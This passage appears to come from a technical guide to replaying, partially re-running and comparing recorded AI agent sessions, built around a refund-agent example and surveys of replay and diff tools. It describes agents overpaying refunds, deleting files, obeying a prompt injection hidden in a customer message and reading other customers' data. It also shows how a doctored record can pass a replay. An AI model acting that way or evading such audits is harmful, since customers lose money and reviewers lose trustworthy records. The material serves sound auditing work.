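2. The harness requests the lookup with the customer's email address. The tool returns the saved details of order 8841 without contacting the database.
3. The harness adds the lookup result to the history and sends the whole history as its next model request. The history is the same as before, so the key matches, and the tool returns the recorded call to `issue_refund`.
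4. The harness requests a refund of $42.00. The tool returns the old confirmation, and no money moves.
5. The harness sends the history again, now with the confirmation, and receives the closing message.

Each model request contains the earlier messages, so the match at event 5 is a fairly strict check. If the harness had changed one character of the lookup result when adding it to the history, the key would not have matched at event 3.

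The list of unused answers can reveal a problem that causes no misses. For example, a harness that stopped after event 3 would leave two recorded answers unused.

### Timestamps and loose matching

Suppose the shop's system prompt includes the current time. The session ran at 14:05 on 3 March, and the reviewer replays it at 09:30 on 10 April. The first prompt now has a different key, so the replay stops at event 1 before it has tested anything.

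The best solution is to record the times the clock returned in the original session and return them again during replay. This requires recording inside the harness, or a way to run the harness with a false clock. A tool that works only on the network has to remove the time from each request before computing the key used to match it to a stored request. Docker's tool does something similar with the random IDs that OpenAI attaches to tool calls, which would otherwise break the match. Removing a customer's name from the stored requests also breaks the match.

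Ignoring part of a request makes matches easier to find, but some of them can be wrong. Suppose the shop refunds damaged parcels only within 30 days of delivery, and this parcel arrived on 2 March. If the tool ignores dates, the prompt dated 10 April matches the one dated 3 March, and the tool returns the recorded approval. Anyone who reads the replayed prompts will see the agent approve a late refund, which it never did.

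Ignoring numbers when matching requests would be worse. If a new version of the harness confused dollars with cents and requested $4,200, the tool would return the old confirmation for $42.00 and the replay would finish normally. OGX's developers argue that looser matching hides bugs, so OGX treats a request as different if it has an extra line break or a temperature of 0.7000001 instead of 0.7.

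Some tools ignore the content of requests and return the recorded answers in their original order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a submission and then a policy. If a change to the prompt reverses the two reads, the agent receives the submission when it asks for the policy. The paper recommends matching each tool call by its arguments and the current state of the simulated system, regardless of order. That works well for tests, where two harmless reads can happen in either order, but a reviewer who wants to confirm the original sequence should count the reversal as a difference.

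The same problem arises when a tool lets a replay continue after a mismatch. *The Log is the Agent* describes a permissive mode, in which code that reads the real clock passes, and a strict mode, in which the same code fails and the tool identifies the event responsible. Bernstein stops at a miss by default but can send the request to the live model instead, which makes the completed session partly a re-execution. Anyone who reports a successful replay to a reviewer should therefore also report the matching rule and the number of misses.

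### What agrepl's perfect score means

agrepl is an open-source replay tool with a published evaluation. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, describes how it sends an agent's outside traffic through a proxy and saves it as a structured record. During a replay, agrepl blocks all outgoing network access and finds the recorded answers with a matching function, K(s), that works on request keys. It also has a way to compare sessions while separating meaningful differences in web headers from noise.

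agrepl's project page describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". That is true of the model and web calls, but the harness does run again. The tool restarts the original command, and the agent's code receives the saved answers as if they came from the network.

Mudasiru replayed five workloads 250 times in total and reports a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible score. Replay cut the median time per step by 98.3%. At that rate, a two-second step would take about 34 milliseconds, which helps a reviewer who wants to run the same session dozens of times with a debugger attached.

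The perfect fidelity is a limited result because no model runs during the replay. When a strict tool takes every answer from the record, each request either gets its original answer or stops the replay. Only the harness could cause a difference, for instance by reading a clock or a local file that the proxy hadn't captured, or by handling two simultaneous answers in a different order. The result shows that nothing of this kind disrupted the five workloads, or that the matching function handled it. Repeating the replays can reveal occasional timing problems, but 250 lookups in five records are much weaker evidence than replays of 250 different sessions would be.

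In all ten of Seyedkazemi Ardebili's scenarios, the replay used recorded model responses and made no live model calls. However, only two of the ten workloads that used tools finished, because the recorder didn't supply the saved tool results. Replayed this way, the refund session would have got past event 1, then tried to look up the order in the real database. In a later description of the tool, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), a replay can also return saved results from MCP tools.

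Both evaluations suggest that returning saved answers is the easy part. A more informative test would use many different agents, including some with local tools and parallel calls, and report how many sessions finish without anyone adjusting the matching rules.

### Other things people call replay

Developers use "replay" for several operations that wouldn't let a reviewer check the refund session this way. The simplest is viewing a log. The later *NovaFabric* lists five kinds of replay, three of which don't run the harness. One of these three, called "exact", only reports whether the session has the fixed environment and seeds that an exact rerun would need.

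Other systems reuse a procedure that worked before. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentRR, which records a successful task, summarises it as an "experience" and uses that to guide an agent through similar tasks. It checks conditions along the way to keep the agent within safe limits. If the shop used AgentRR, it could record one good refund and follow the same procedure for the next customer, but it would then be handling a new order and paying out real money. An unrelated software package, also called agentrr, instead serves recorded answers to the agent's original code.

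*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops using the model after the first run. It turns the recorded tool calls into a template, with blanks for changing values such as the date, then runs the tools directly. In 100 runs of one template, it used the same tools in the same order every time. This is useful for a routine job such as logging the weather, but it also repeats any mistake in the first run, and it does not show what happened in an earlier session.

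Engineers who run model servers use replay to reproduce a workload. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentReplay*, wanted to compare server set-ups fairly, but the same coding task could require very different amounts of work from one run to the next. When they ran two tasks 50 times each with greedy decoding, 31 runs of one task got stuck in unproductive loops. Their system makes the model do all its usual computation but replaces each token it chooses with the recorded one. It doesn't run the tools but waits as long as they originally took. For the task with the loops, this reduced the standard deviation of total time from 115% of the average to 1.3%. Because the system forces every token, it can't show what the model would have chosen.

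NVIDIA's *Agent Trace Replay* describes a system that keeps even less of the original session. By default it saves the timing and length of each request and which parts of the prompts were shared, but not the prompts, responses or tool arguments themselves. During replay, it sends made-up text with the same pattern. The trace of the refund session would show three model requests and the gaps between them, but nothing about an order or $42.00.

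### What a successful replay proves

A successful replay shows that, given the recorded answers, this version of the harness makes the recorded requests. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes this as internal consistency under the recorded conditions, with no claim about the outside world.

The replay can still be valuable. If the shop gives the reviewer a harness whose prompts differ from those in the record, the replay will stop, and the shop will have to explain why. If the replay succeeds, the reviewer can pause the harness just before the refund and check which rules it applied. But two versions of a harness can make the same outside requests while doing different things internally. Suppose that after the complaint, the shop added a check that requires a manager to approve refunds over $50. Comparing the amount with the limit takes no outside request, and this refund is within the limit,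 so the replay will succeed with either version. To establish which version ran in the original session, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as deployment records.

The result also depends on what the reviewer compares. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* examined 71 past failures from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and checked reconstructed runs against the printed output, the database and the final verdict. Two reconstruction methods differed by 26 in the number of runs they accepted, but by only four when the test was the database or the verdict. A reviewer concerned with money would reasonably care more about the database than the printed output, but should choose the test before seeing the results.

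A replay can't show that the model would approve the refund again, or that the record is true. Suppose someone at the shop wants the record to show a refund of $24.00. If they change only the model's response at event 3, the harness will request $24.00 at event 4, find no match and stop. If they change the amount everywhere, the replay will finish without a miss. They could also rewrite the closing message at event 5 without causing a miss, because no later request includes it.

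A digital signature can reveal changes made after signing. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested three kinds of tampering, and the recorder's checks rejected all of them. But anyone who controls the signing key can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it.

Checking whether a record is true requires evidence from outside it. For coding agents, *reproducible agent trajectory* describes a short program that reruns the recorded shell commands and compares the new output with the recorded output, character by character. If a command always gives the same output from the same starting files, a mismatch suggests that the record is wrong or incomplete. A reviewer shouldn't reissue a refund to test the record, but can ask the payment company whether it sent the customer $42.00.

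## Re-running part of a recorded session

The shop can't use a full replay to test a fix. If it rewrites the refund tool after a bad payment and replays the session, the replay tool returns the saved confirmation and the new code never runs. Cut-point replay runs the calls at chosen boundaries live and returns recorded results for the rest. The live part can be ordinary code, such as the refund tool, or the model, which then generates new responses from a chosen point in the session.

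### Testing a corrected refund tool

Suppose that in another session the model mistook the order number for the price and requested a refund of $8,841 for order 8841, and the tool paid it. The shop then adds a $500 limit to `issue_refund` and wants to know whether the limit would have stopped this payment.

1. The harness starts again from the customer's message. The replay tool returns the recorded call to `lookup_order` and the recorded order details.
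2. At event 3, the replay tool returns the recorded call to `issue_refund` for $8,841, so the model has no chance to pick a better amount.
3. At event 4, the harness runs the new refund tool with those arguments, connected to a test payment account.
4. The new tool refuses the request, so the test passes. The old tool would have paid $8,841 from the test account, and the test would have failed.

Re-executing the whole session would be a worse test, because the model might request $42.00 the second time and never reach the limit.

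The shop also has to decide whether to replay event 5, the agent's closing message, or run it live. The recorded message promises the customer a refund that the new tool has just refused. This mismatch doesn't matter if the test is only about the payment, but the shop would have to run event 5 live to see how the agent explains the refusal.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for tests of this kind. A developer marks each boundary in the agent's code, and Chronicle saves the input and output every time the program crosses one. During a replay, it finds each saved output by the boundary's name and a count. It stops with an error if the new code makes more or fewer calls than the original did to a boundary served from the recording, but it doesn't detect the same calls made in a different order.

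### What Chronicle's tests caught

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents, each involving a tool without a safety check and a corrected version with one. In one, the agent issued a refund equal to the order number. In another, it sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the customer had asked for a trade of about $1,000. The other four were a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file.

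For all six, the cut-point test failed with the faulty tool and passed both with the corrected tool and with a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul compared this with a baseline that used the recorded result at every boundary. The baseline rejected the corrected tools too, because it returned the recorded unsafe result whatever the new code did.

They also fully replayed the six incidents 20 times, with no divergence and no model calls. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call. When they timed a small real model on a laptop, any delay from recording was too small to distinguish from normal variation between calls.

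To find out what else the tests would catch, they made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests caught 51 of the 192 changed versions, known as mutants, and the baseline caught none.

No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the 141 survivors, because the change either affected code that the recorded request never reached or made no difference to the decision on that request. For example, a limit that blocks refunds of "$500 or more" instead of "more than $500" still blocks one of $8,841. The other 31 survivors changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label. None of the survivors let the recorded unsafe action through. A cut-point test is therefore good evidence that a fix blocks a particular recorded action, but the shop would need other requests, including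 one for exactly $500, to test the limit properly.

Chawla and Koul acknowledge important limits to their evaluation. They used simulated models that always gave the same response, so the 20 identical replays show that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with a real provider. They also wrote the incidents, safety checks and tests together. The six sessions have only three steps each, with no loops or retries, and Chronicle doesn't yet handle parallel tool calls.

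### Letting the model decide again

A reviewer can also replay the recorded session up to a chosen step and then let the model continue live. This should reproduce a failure more often than starting again from the customer's message, because the model continues from the same history as in the original session.

*Repair or Resample?* compared full and partial reruns of 536 failed sessions of multi-agent systems doing web tasks. Full reruns reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts. Reusing the recorded steps before the failure and running the rest live reproduced it in 80.78%. The benefit was limited because most sessions failed so early that only two or three steps could be reused. When at least nine steps could be reused, the advantage was about 26 percentage points. A language model judged whether each failure was the same as the original, and a manual check of 72 judgments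 found five clear errors.

Everything after the cut can still change. In one of these sessions, Wikipedia answered the agent's original request normally but rejected the same request during the rerun because it had received too many requests.

The model's choices also vary between runs, so a live continuation that succeeds may have done so by luck. The same researchers reran 54 sessions that had originally succeeded, three times each from the start. More than half of the 162 reruns failed, even though the agent had not changed. A failed session can likewise succeed on a rerun without a fix.

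### Finding the step that settled the outcome

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses repeated continuations to work out which step caused a failure. The method treats a session as a sequence

s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y

Here s₀ is the starting state, and the state before each later decision is the full prompt the model receives at that point. Each a is an action the model takes, and each o is the observation returned, usually a tool result. The outcome y is a score from 0 to 1. For the refund session, y could be 1 if the customer received the wrong amount and 0 otherwise.

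The reviewer changes one thing at a chosen step and lets the agent decide everything after it again. Shah defines five such interventions.

| Intervention | What changes | Example from the $8,841 session |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model chooses again | The model sees the order details again and makes a new choice |
| Set the action | The reviewer chooses the action | The harness requests $42.00 |
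| Set the observation | The reviewer replaces a tool result | The lookup returns the price with a clear label |
| Edit the context | The reviewer changes the history | The system prompt includes a rule about refund limits |
| Change the policy | Another model takes over | A newer model handles event 3 onwards |

A single continuation shows only one possible outcome, so Shah runs many and reports the share of bad ones with a Wilson confidence interval. Suppose the reviewer resamples event 3 twenty times and gets six wrong refunds. The estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. With 60 wrong refunds in 200 continuations, the interval narrows to about 24% to 37%.

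Resampling an early step is a problem because the model also has to make all the later decisions again. For example, the model might always make the same lookup at event 1 but confuse the order number with the price 30% of the time at event 3.

| Step the reviewer resamples | Model calls that run live | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | 1, 3 and 5 | 30% |
| Event 3 | 3 and 5 | 30% |
| Event 5 | 5 | 100% |

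The original session ended in a wrong refund, so resampling either event 1 or event 3 appears to reduce the rate of wrong refunds by 70 percentage points. Event 1 was a harmless lookup that seems important only because resampling it also resamples event 3.

Shah's point-of-commitment rule selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example it selects event 3, because by event 5 nothing the model writes can bring the money back. If a late step rescues the session only occasionally, the reviewer may need many continuations before that step's interval excludes zero.

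The rule selects the last step that offered a good chance to avoid the failure, but the trouble may have begun earlier. In Shah's main example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the rule selects the step where the model decided to obey it. A developer might reasonably prefer to filter the message before the model reads it.

### When two steps cause a failure together

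Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a second model reviews the shop's refunds, and the $8,841 goes out only because the first model requests the wrong amount and the second approves it. Assume that each model would make its mistake 30% of the time when re-run, independently of the other.

If both models choose again, the wrong refund happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the two mistakes account for the remaining 0.91. But Shah's single-step method gives the request an effect of 0.91, because resampling it also resamples the review, and gives the review an effect of 0.70. These add up to 1.61, far more than the 0.91 that the two mistakes account for.

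Shapley values, from game theory, divide the 0.91 among the recorded actions without counting any of it twice. The calculation fixes the actions one at a time and measures how much each raises the probability of the bad outcome.

- With neither action fixed, the probability is 0.09.
- Fixing the request first raises it to 0.30, so the request gets 0.21. Fixing the review as well raises it to 1, so the review gets 0.70.
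- Fixing them in the opposite order gives 0.21 to the review and 0.70 to the request.
- The average over both orders is 0.455 each, which adds up to 0.91.

Shah tested the method on an artificial session with the same structure and an irrelevant third step. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their total was 0.909, compared with the exact value of 0.91. In another artificial session, the point-of-commitment rule found the step that Shah had made decisive. These tests show that the calculations work when the causes are known and the steps are simple. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Shah validated the method only on artificial cases and gave no figures for how faithfully it restores a real session.

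Real sessions are harder in two ways. A session with 24 model calls has about 17 million combinations of fixed and resampled actions, so Shah samples random orderings within a set budget. A fixed action may also make no sense once an earlier step changes. For example, if resampling event 1 leads the model to ask for a photo of the damage, keeping event 3 fixed makes the harness refund an order that the agent hasn't looked up.

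### Restoring files and hidden state

Before a live continuation can start, its environment has to be in the same state as it was at the cut. The environment is the order database in the refund session, and the files and running programs for a coding agent.

Restored files and the memory of running programs have to come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a reviewer restores only the files, a program that is still running may have file contents in memory that no longer exist. The DeltaBox system saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, and it restores both files and memory in about 2 milliseconds on average. Copying the files back and repeating the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds in the same kind of workload. That delay would be fine for a single test but slow for hundreds of continuations.

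Repeating the recorded commands in a fresh environment can still work well. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, rebuilt 708 branches of coding sessions this way, and 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands gave the same return code as before. But a return code usually shows only whether a command succeeded, so matching codes don't prove that the files were identical.

Even a snapshot that passes a detailed check can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each snapshot always behaved identically, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, every copy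 matched the original. The final grade never changed in these tests, so the omission may not always matter. However, the experiment used a fixed set of actions instead of a model.

They recommend measuring how often a restored session matches an uninterrupted one and publishing the result as a "replay certificate". Comparing restored copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault.

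*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* gives an example with more serious consequences. Two reconstructions of a session matched in their printed output, database changes and final verdict. When the researchers ran the same short program in both, one accepted a login token and the other rejected it. The program had logged out first, which cancelled that token in only one reconstruction. The earlier checks hadn't covered the list of cancelled tokens because the simulated service kept it outside the database.

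### Tools that change the outside world

Restoring a computer doesn't reverse what an agent has done elsewhere. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with compensating actions, which undo earlier changes. Before an agent changes a remote database, the system saves the original rows so that it can put them back later. In tests on system and database administration, managing state this way added 1% to 3% to the completion time.

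A refund is harder to undo. The shop could charge the customer's card for $8,841, but the customer would see both transactions and might already have spent the money. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, notes that payments, messages and deletions often can't be literally undone. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

Live tools should therefore run in a sandbox, with a simulated payment service that returns realistic confirmations and errors. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools throughout, and Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox for any destructive tool. The reviewer should also check the payment service's own log. In *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a workflow crashed after its first step, and restoring it from a saved checkpoint ran that step again. The workflow's internal counter was correct at the end, so the duplicate appeared only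 in a separate log of outside effects. Similarly, the shop's harness could show one refund when the customer had received two.

### Access to the same model

A different model can't replace the original in a re-run. Gonuguntla let coding agents work through about 30% of a task and then switched to another model. The new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. When the same model continued, its next action differed in 6% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and how it was served.

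After one of these early switches, an average of at most 8% of the remaining recorded steps still matched what happened. So a reviewer can't estimate how a newer model would have handled the refund by replacing one response and keeping the rest of the record. The tools and the model have to run live from that point. If the provider has withdrawn the original model, continuations with its successor show only what the successor would do.

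Even if a reviewer re-runs a Claude Opus 5.5 session on the original model, Anthropic's check for edited histories could prevent them from changing the session's context.

### How many continuations a reviewer needs

One run is enough to check code that always does the same thing with the same input. If the new refund tool blocks the recorded $8,841 request once, it will block it every time.

A single run of the model shows only that an outcome is possible. If the model requests $8,841 again, the reviewer knows it can repeat the mistake from this point in the session. If it requests $42.00, the reviewer knows it can also get the amount right, but not how often it does or whether a change to the prompt is the reason.

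To credit a correction with a success, the reviewer has to compare the results of continuing from the same point with the correction and with the original action. Canale and Soulis (2026) made this comparison in *ReplayRCA* for 62 failed sessions in a simulated online shop. They asked models to propose one replacement action for each session, then ran five continuations with the replacement and five "placebo" continuations with the agent's original action. When they picked a step at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction.

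If a particular session had that success rate, one success after a correction would be weak evidence that the correction helped, since it would happen by luck more than a quarter of the time. Five successes in a row would happen by luck only about 0.2% of the time.

The comparison can also show that a correction makes things worse. One of the 62 sessions failed because an email to a customer about compensation for late deliveries was missing or incomplete. Seven models proposed a better email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email. Another model instead changed the amount of the last refund, and all five continuations failed, whereas three of the five with the original refund succeeded. If the shop claims that a new prompt would have prevented the $8,841 refund, the reviewer should ask how often the old prompt also prevents it when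 the session is re-run from the same point.

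## Comparing two sessions step by step

A re-execution gives the reviewer a second session to set beside the original. Suppose the shop re-executes the refund session in a simulated shop, and this time the agent looks up the refund policy before paying. The customer still gets $42.00. As lists of steps, the two sessions are:

- Original: model call, lookup, model call, refund, model call
- Rerun: model call, lookup, model call, policy, model call, refund, model call

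A text diff, which programmers use to compare two versions of a file, would mark nearly every line of the two records as different. Every event has a new timestamp, every tool call has a new random ID, and the agent has probably worded its closing message differently. Rewording an early response also changes every later model request, because each request repeats the earlier conversation. The reviewer would have to find the policy lookup among all these changes.

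To compare two sessions usefully, a tool has to remove the fields that always differ, decide which steps are comparable, match them, compare the contents of each matched pair and report the results. A bad choice at any of these stages can hide an important difference.

### Removing fields that carry no meaning

Normalisation means removing or rewriting fields that differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. A sensible set of rules for the refund session might look like this.

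| Field | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time of each event | Remove | It always differs |
| Date in the system prompt | Keep | The model read it and may have acted on it |
| Random tool-call IDs | Replace with "call 1", "call 2" and so on | The IDs link each call to its result |
| Confirmation number | Replace with a placeholder | A missing confirmation should still show up |
| Order number, amount, recipient | Keep | A difference here could cost somebody money |

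Skipping this stage produces false differences. For example, agx_core's *diff_align.rs* is the matching code for a tool that shows two sessions side by side in a terminal. In one of its tests, two file reads differ only in their IDs, and the code labels them as different.

Coding agents have the same problem with file paths, since each run may use a different working folder. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) converts every path to one relative to the project's folder, because some models write out the full path and others don't.

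A tool that records network traffic also has to handle headers, the lines of metadata that accompany each web request and response. agrepl's comparison sorts differences in headers into a signal tier and a noise tier. Mudasiru writes that headers added by content delivery networks (servers that keep copies of web pages close to their users) are one reason a run can't be repeated exactly. The name of the server that sent a page is almost always noise, but a header specifying a one-minute wait before retrying could explain why the agent gave up on a tool. The right tier can depend on the investigation. If the reviewer suspects that the agent read an outdated copy of the refund policy, the header with the age of that copy is evidence.

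One way to find noisy fields is to run the agent twice with nothing changed and list what differs. *reeltime*, a debugger for agents, has a command for finding what makes an agent irreproducible. The reviewer shouldn't ignore everything on such a list, because some differences matter, such as two identical runs refunding different amounts.

The shop should also decide what it wants to compare before it starts recording. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that the level of comparison determines which fields the recorder has to preserve. Redaction can introduce differences if it hides the same value in two different ways.

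### Deciding which steps are comparable

agx_core treats two steps as comparable if they have the same type and, for tool steps, the same tool name. Its developers rejected matching by content because agents repeat a lot of boilerplate, which would pair unrelated steps. They also chose not to pair different tools. If one agent reads a file where the other writes one, the display shows a step missing on each side, so the reader can see that the agents chose different tools.

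Other designs ignore more detail. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compares an agent's runs with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions. It reduces each tool call to a short signature such as `Bash:python` and aligns the two lists of signatures with a standard Python routine. This keeps a long comparison readable, but a Python script that runs tests and one that deletes a database could have the same signature.

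The tool TraceProbe, described in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026), uses a stricter rule. It sorts each step of a coding session into one of nine types, such as reading a file, searching or running a command, and records the step's target and effect. Two steps match only if their types, targets and effects are all compatible. Edits to different files don't match, nor do a failed and a successful run of the same command.

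Strict matching can make one changed step look like two unrelated ones. Suppose the rerun had refunded $4,200 instead of $42.00. If the matching rule included the amount, the report would show one refund removed and another added, perhaps many lines apart. With a looser rule, the tool would pair the two refunds and show the amounts side by side. For most reviews, it seems better to match steps loosely and then compare their contents strictly.

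### Matching the steps

The simplest method compares the steps at the same position in each session. *trace-diff*, a small library, works this way and ignores timestamps and noisy IDs. Comparing only the step types in the refund example gives this result.

| Position | Original | Rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | Model call | Same |
| 2 | Lookup | Lookup | Same |
| 3 | Model call | Model call | Same |
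| 4 | Refund | Policy | Changed |
| 5 | Model call | Model call | Same |
| 6 | (none) | Refund | Added |
| 7 | (none) | Model call | Added |

The report would list one changed step and two added ones, wrongly suggesting that the agent replaced the refund with a policy lookup and then issued the refund anyway. The match at position 5 is also wrong, because the model call there produced the closing message in the original and the refund request in the rerun. One extra step misaligns everything after it, just as one added word does in a token-by-token comparison.

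Most of the more careful tools look for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of steps that appears in both sessions in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest such list for the first i steps of the original and the first j steps of the rerun. L is 0 if either i or j is 0. Otherwise:

- If step i of the original is comparable with step j of the rerun, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1.
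- If not, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

Filling in the table row by row gives these values.

| Original ↓ / Rerun → | Model | Lookup | Model | Policy | Model | Refund | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refund | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

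The 5 in the bottom right corner means all five original steps have a match, so the rerun added only two steps, the policy lookup and one model call. The tool works backwards from that corner to find the matched pairs. The table has one cell for every pair of steps, so two sessions of 2,000 steps each need four million cells, which agx_core's developers consider trivial.

The table doesn't settle which model call is the added one. The original's second model call could pair with the rerun's second or its third, and either choice gives five matches. Working backwards by agx_core's rule pairs it with the third. Both of those calls request a refund, so their outputs look the same, and the report shows a model call and a policy lookup inserted before them. (agx itself has no separate step for a model call that only requests a tool, so it wouldn't face this tie.)

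Pairing the original's second model call with the rerun's second is more useful to a reviewer, because both calls received the same history but one requested a refund and the other requested the policy. A tool can favour this pairing by also comparing the calls' inputs. *NovaFabric* first pairs model calls by the identifier of the operation that started them, if that identifier is unique on both sides. It then finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of identical requests and pairs the remaining calls by their position between those matches.

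When the records are clean, this method pairs the second model call correctly without using the identifiers. But matching the next pair by position would put the original's closing message beside the rerun's refund request. Even a good matching method can produce poor pairs after the sessions diverge.

### Finding the first divergence

The first divergence is the earliest matched point at which two sessions differ in a way that counts. In the example, both sessions' first model calls request the order lookup, and both lookups return the same order. The second model calls receive the same history but return different tool calls, so the first divergence is in the output of the second model call. The policy lookup that follows results from this divergence.

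Docker's package *replay* (2026) looks only for this point. It compares two saved sessions and, despite its name, doesn't rerun either. It goes through the model's turns in order, compares the tools and arguments requested in each turn, and stops at the first difference. For the refund example, it would report one matching turn and then a difference in tool calls.

The package ignores the model's wording because, according to its documentation, wording differs between almost any two runs. It includes the turns of any helper agents at the point where the main agent delegated to them. Without those turns, two runs could look identical even if their helpers had done entirely different things.

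This design works well for a developer who wants to know why a task that worked yesterday fails today, but it leaves out things a reviewer may need. The package would miss a support agent's closing message that promised the customer $420, because that message isn't a tool call. It can also flag differences in wording when the text is part of a tool call's arguments. If the agent sends emails with a tool, every rephrased email counts as a divergence.

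Stopping at the first difference is harder to defend in an external review, because later steps may contain the harm. Docker's developers argue that everything after the first difference follows from it, so comparing the rest only adds noise. But if the rerun had checked the policy and then refunded $4,200, the report would include only the policy lookup.

Reviewers can start reading at the first divergence, though it may be unrelated to why a run failed. Shu and colleagues compared failed coding runs with successful runs on the same task, and looked for the first point where the failed run worked on a different function (a named block of code) from the successful one. The median divergence came about 20 steps before the failed run ended, early enough to guide an inspection. They caution that the divergence doesn't prove why the run failed. Its location also depends on which successful run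 the reviewer chooses for the comparison.

### The same tool with a harmful argument

A tool that continues past the first divergence has to rate how serious each difference is. agx_core labels each matched pair either "match" or "differ", so a reworded greeting and a refund of $4,200 instead of $42.00 would both get "differ".

Adding up the differences into one score can be worse. *AgentLTL* (2026) measures how far an agent's tool calls are from a reference list. Adding a call, removing one, or replacing it with a call to a different tool counts as 1, and using the same tool with different arguments counts as 0.5. The distance d is the smallest total for the changes needed to turn one list into the other, and the agent's reward in training is exp(−d).

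With the original refund session as the reference, the rerun has one extra call, the policy lookup, which gives it a distance of 1 and a reward of about 0.37. A run that made the same two calls as the original but refunded $4,200 would have a distance of 0.5 and a reward of about 0.61. The run that overpaid the customer by $4,158 would therefore score higher than the one that checked the policy. That may be acceptable for teaching an agent to follow a procedure, where most wrong arguments do less damage, but a reviewer shouldn't use such a score to decide which sessions are safe to skip.

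A better approach is to write rules for individual fields. In the shop example, the amount, order number and recipient would have to match exactly, while a free-text note to the customer could vary. Someone who knows the tools has to write these rules, so an outside reviewer may need the shop's help.

### Parallel branches and repeated calls

LCS matches steps only when they occur in the same sequence in both runs, even if the sequence doesn't matter. Suppose the agent requests the order and the policy at the same time, and the answers arrive in a different sequence in each run. LCS can match only one of the two calls, and reports the other as removed from one place and added in another. agx_core has a test with this result. TraceProbe looks for reordered steps after matching, which helps the reader recognise such cases.

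Another solution is to compare the dependencies between steps instead of their order. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026, from a workshop at the VLDB database conference) builds a graph from each session. It collects the identifiers, file names and web addresses in each tool call's result, and links that call to any later call that uses one of them. In the refund session, the lookup returned order 8841 and the refund used that number, so the graph links the two. Two independent lookups are not linked, so swapping them does not change the graph.

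To compare several sessions, the system groups similar tool calls by their names, inputs, outputs and positions in the graph, then merges each group into one node on a joint graph. This makes it easy to see which steps many sessions share and which branches only one session took.

The refund example shows a weakness of this method. The agent reads the policy and then decides to pay, but nothing from the policy appears in the refund call's arguments. A graph built only from copied values would show no later step depending on the policy lookup, though the lookup may have determined whether the customer got any money. Wu and colleagues also look for weaker connections, such as shared terms, and let a language model propose changes to the graph. They keep these links distinguishable from the exact ones, and a reviewer should insist on that distinction.

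The evaluation is preliminary. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in 10 sessions and call the early results promising, but give no figures. In one of two worked cases, they compared three runs of a genetics task and found that the best-scoring run took a direct path while the others had detours. They say they haven't tuned the weights used for grouping or tested the system on very long sessions.

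Repeated calls cause trouble for all these methods. If the rerun refunds the customer twice, LCS matches only one of the refunds, and it may be either one. The joint graph can merge both into one point, so a reader has to check the count attached to it. *HATS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its screen, uses a language model to match steps that do the same thing or achieve the same sub-goal. Several agent steps can match one reference step, and together they count as one match. This is reasonable when one agent needs three clicks to do what another did in one, but it could also make a double refund look like a perfect match.

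### Comparing where the sessions ended

The reviewer can compare what each session left behind and ignore the steps. For the shop, that means the order database and the payment service's records. A double refund would show up as $84.00. For a coding agent, reviewers usually compare the files it changed.

Two sessions can reach the same final state through very different steps. In an example from Shu and colleagues, two coding agents fixed the same bug, one in 10 steps and the other in 49, with repeated failures. A reviewer who cares only about the fix can treat them as equal. But an agent that read other customers' orders before issuing the right refund would also leave the same final state as one that issued the refund without reading them.

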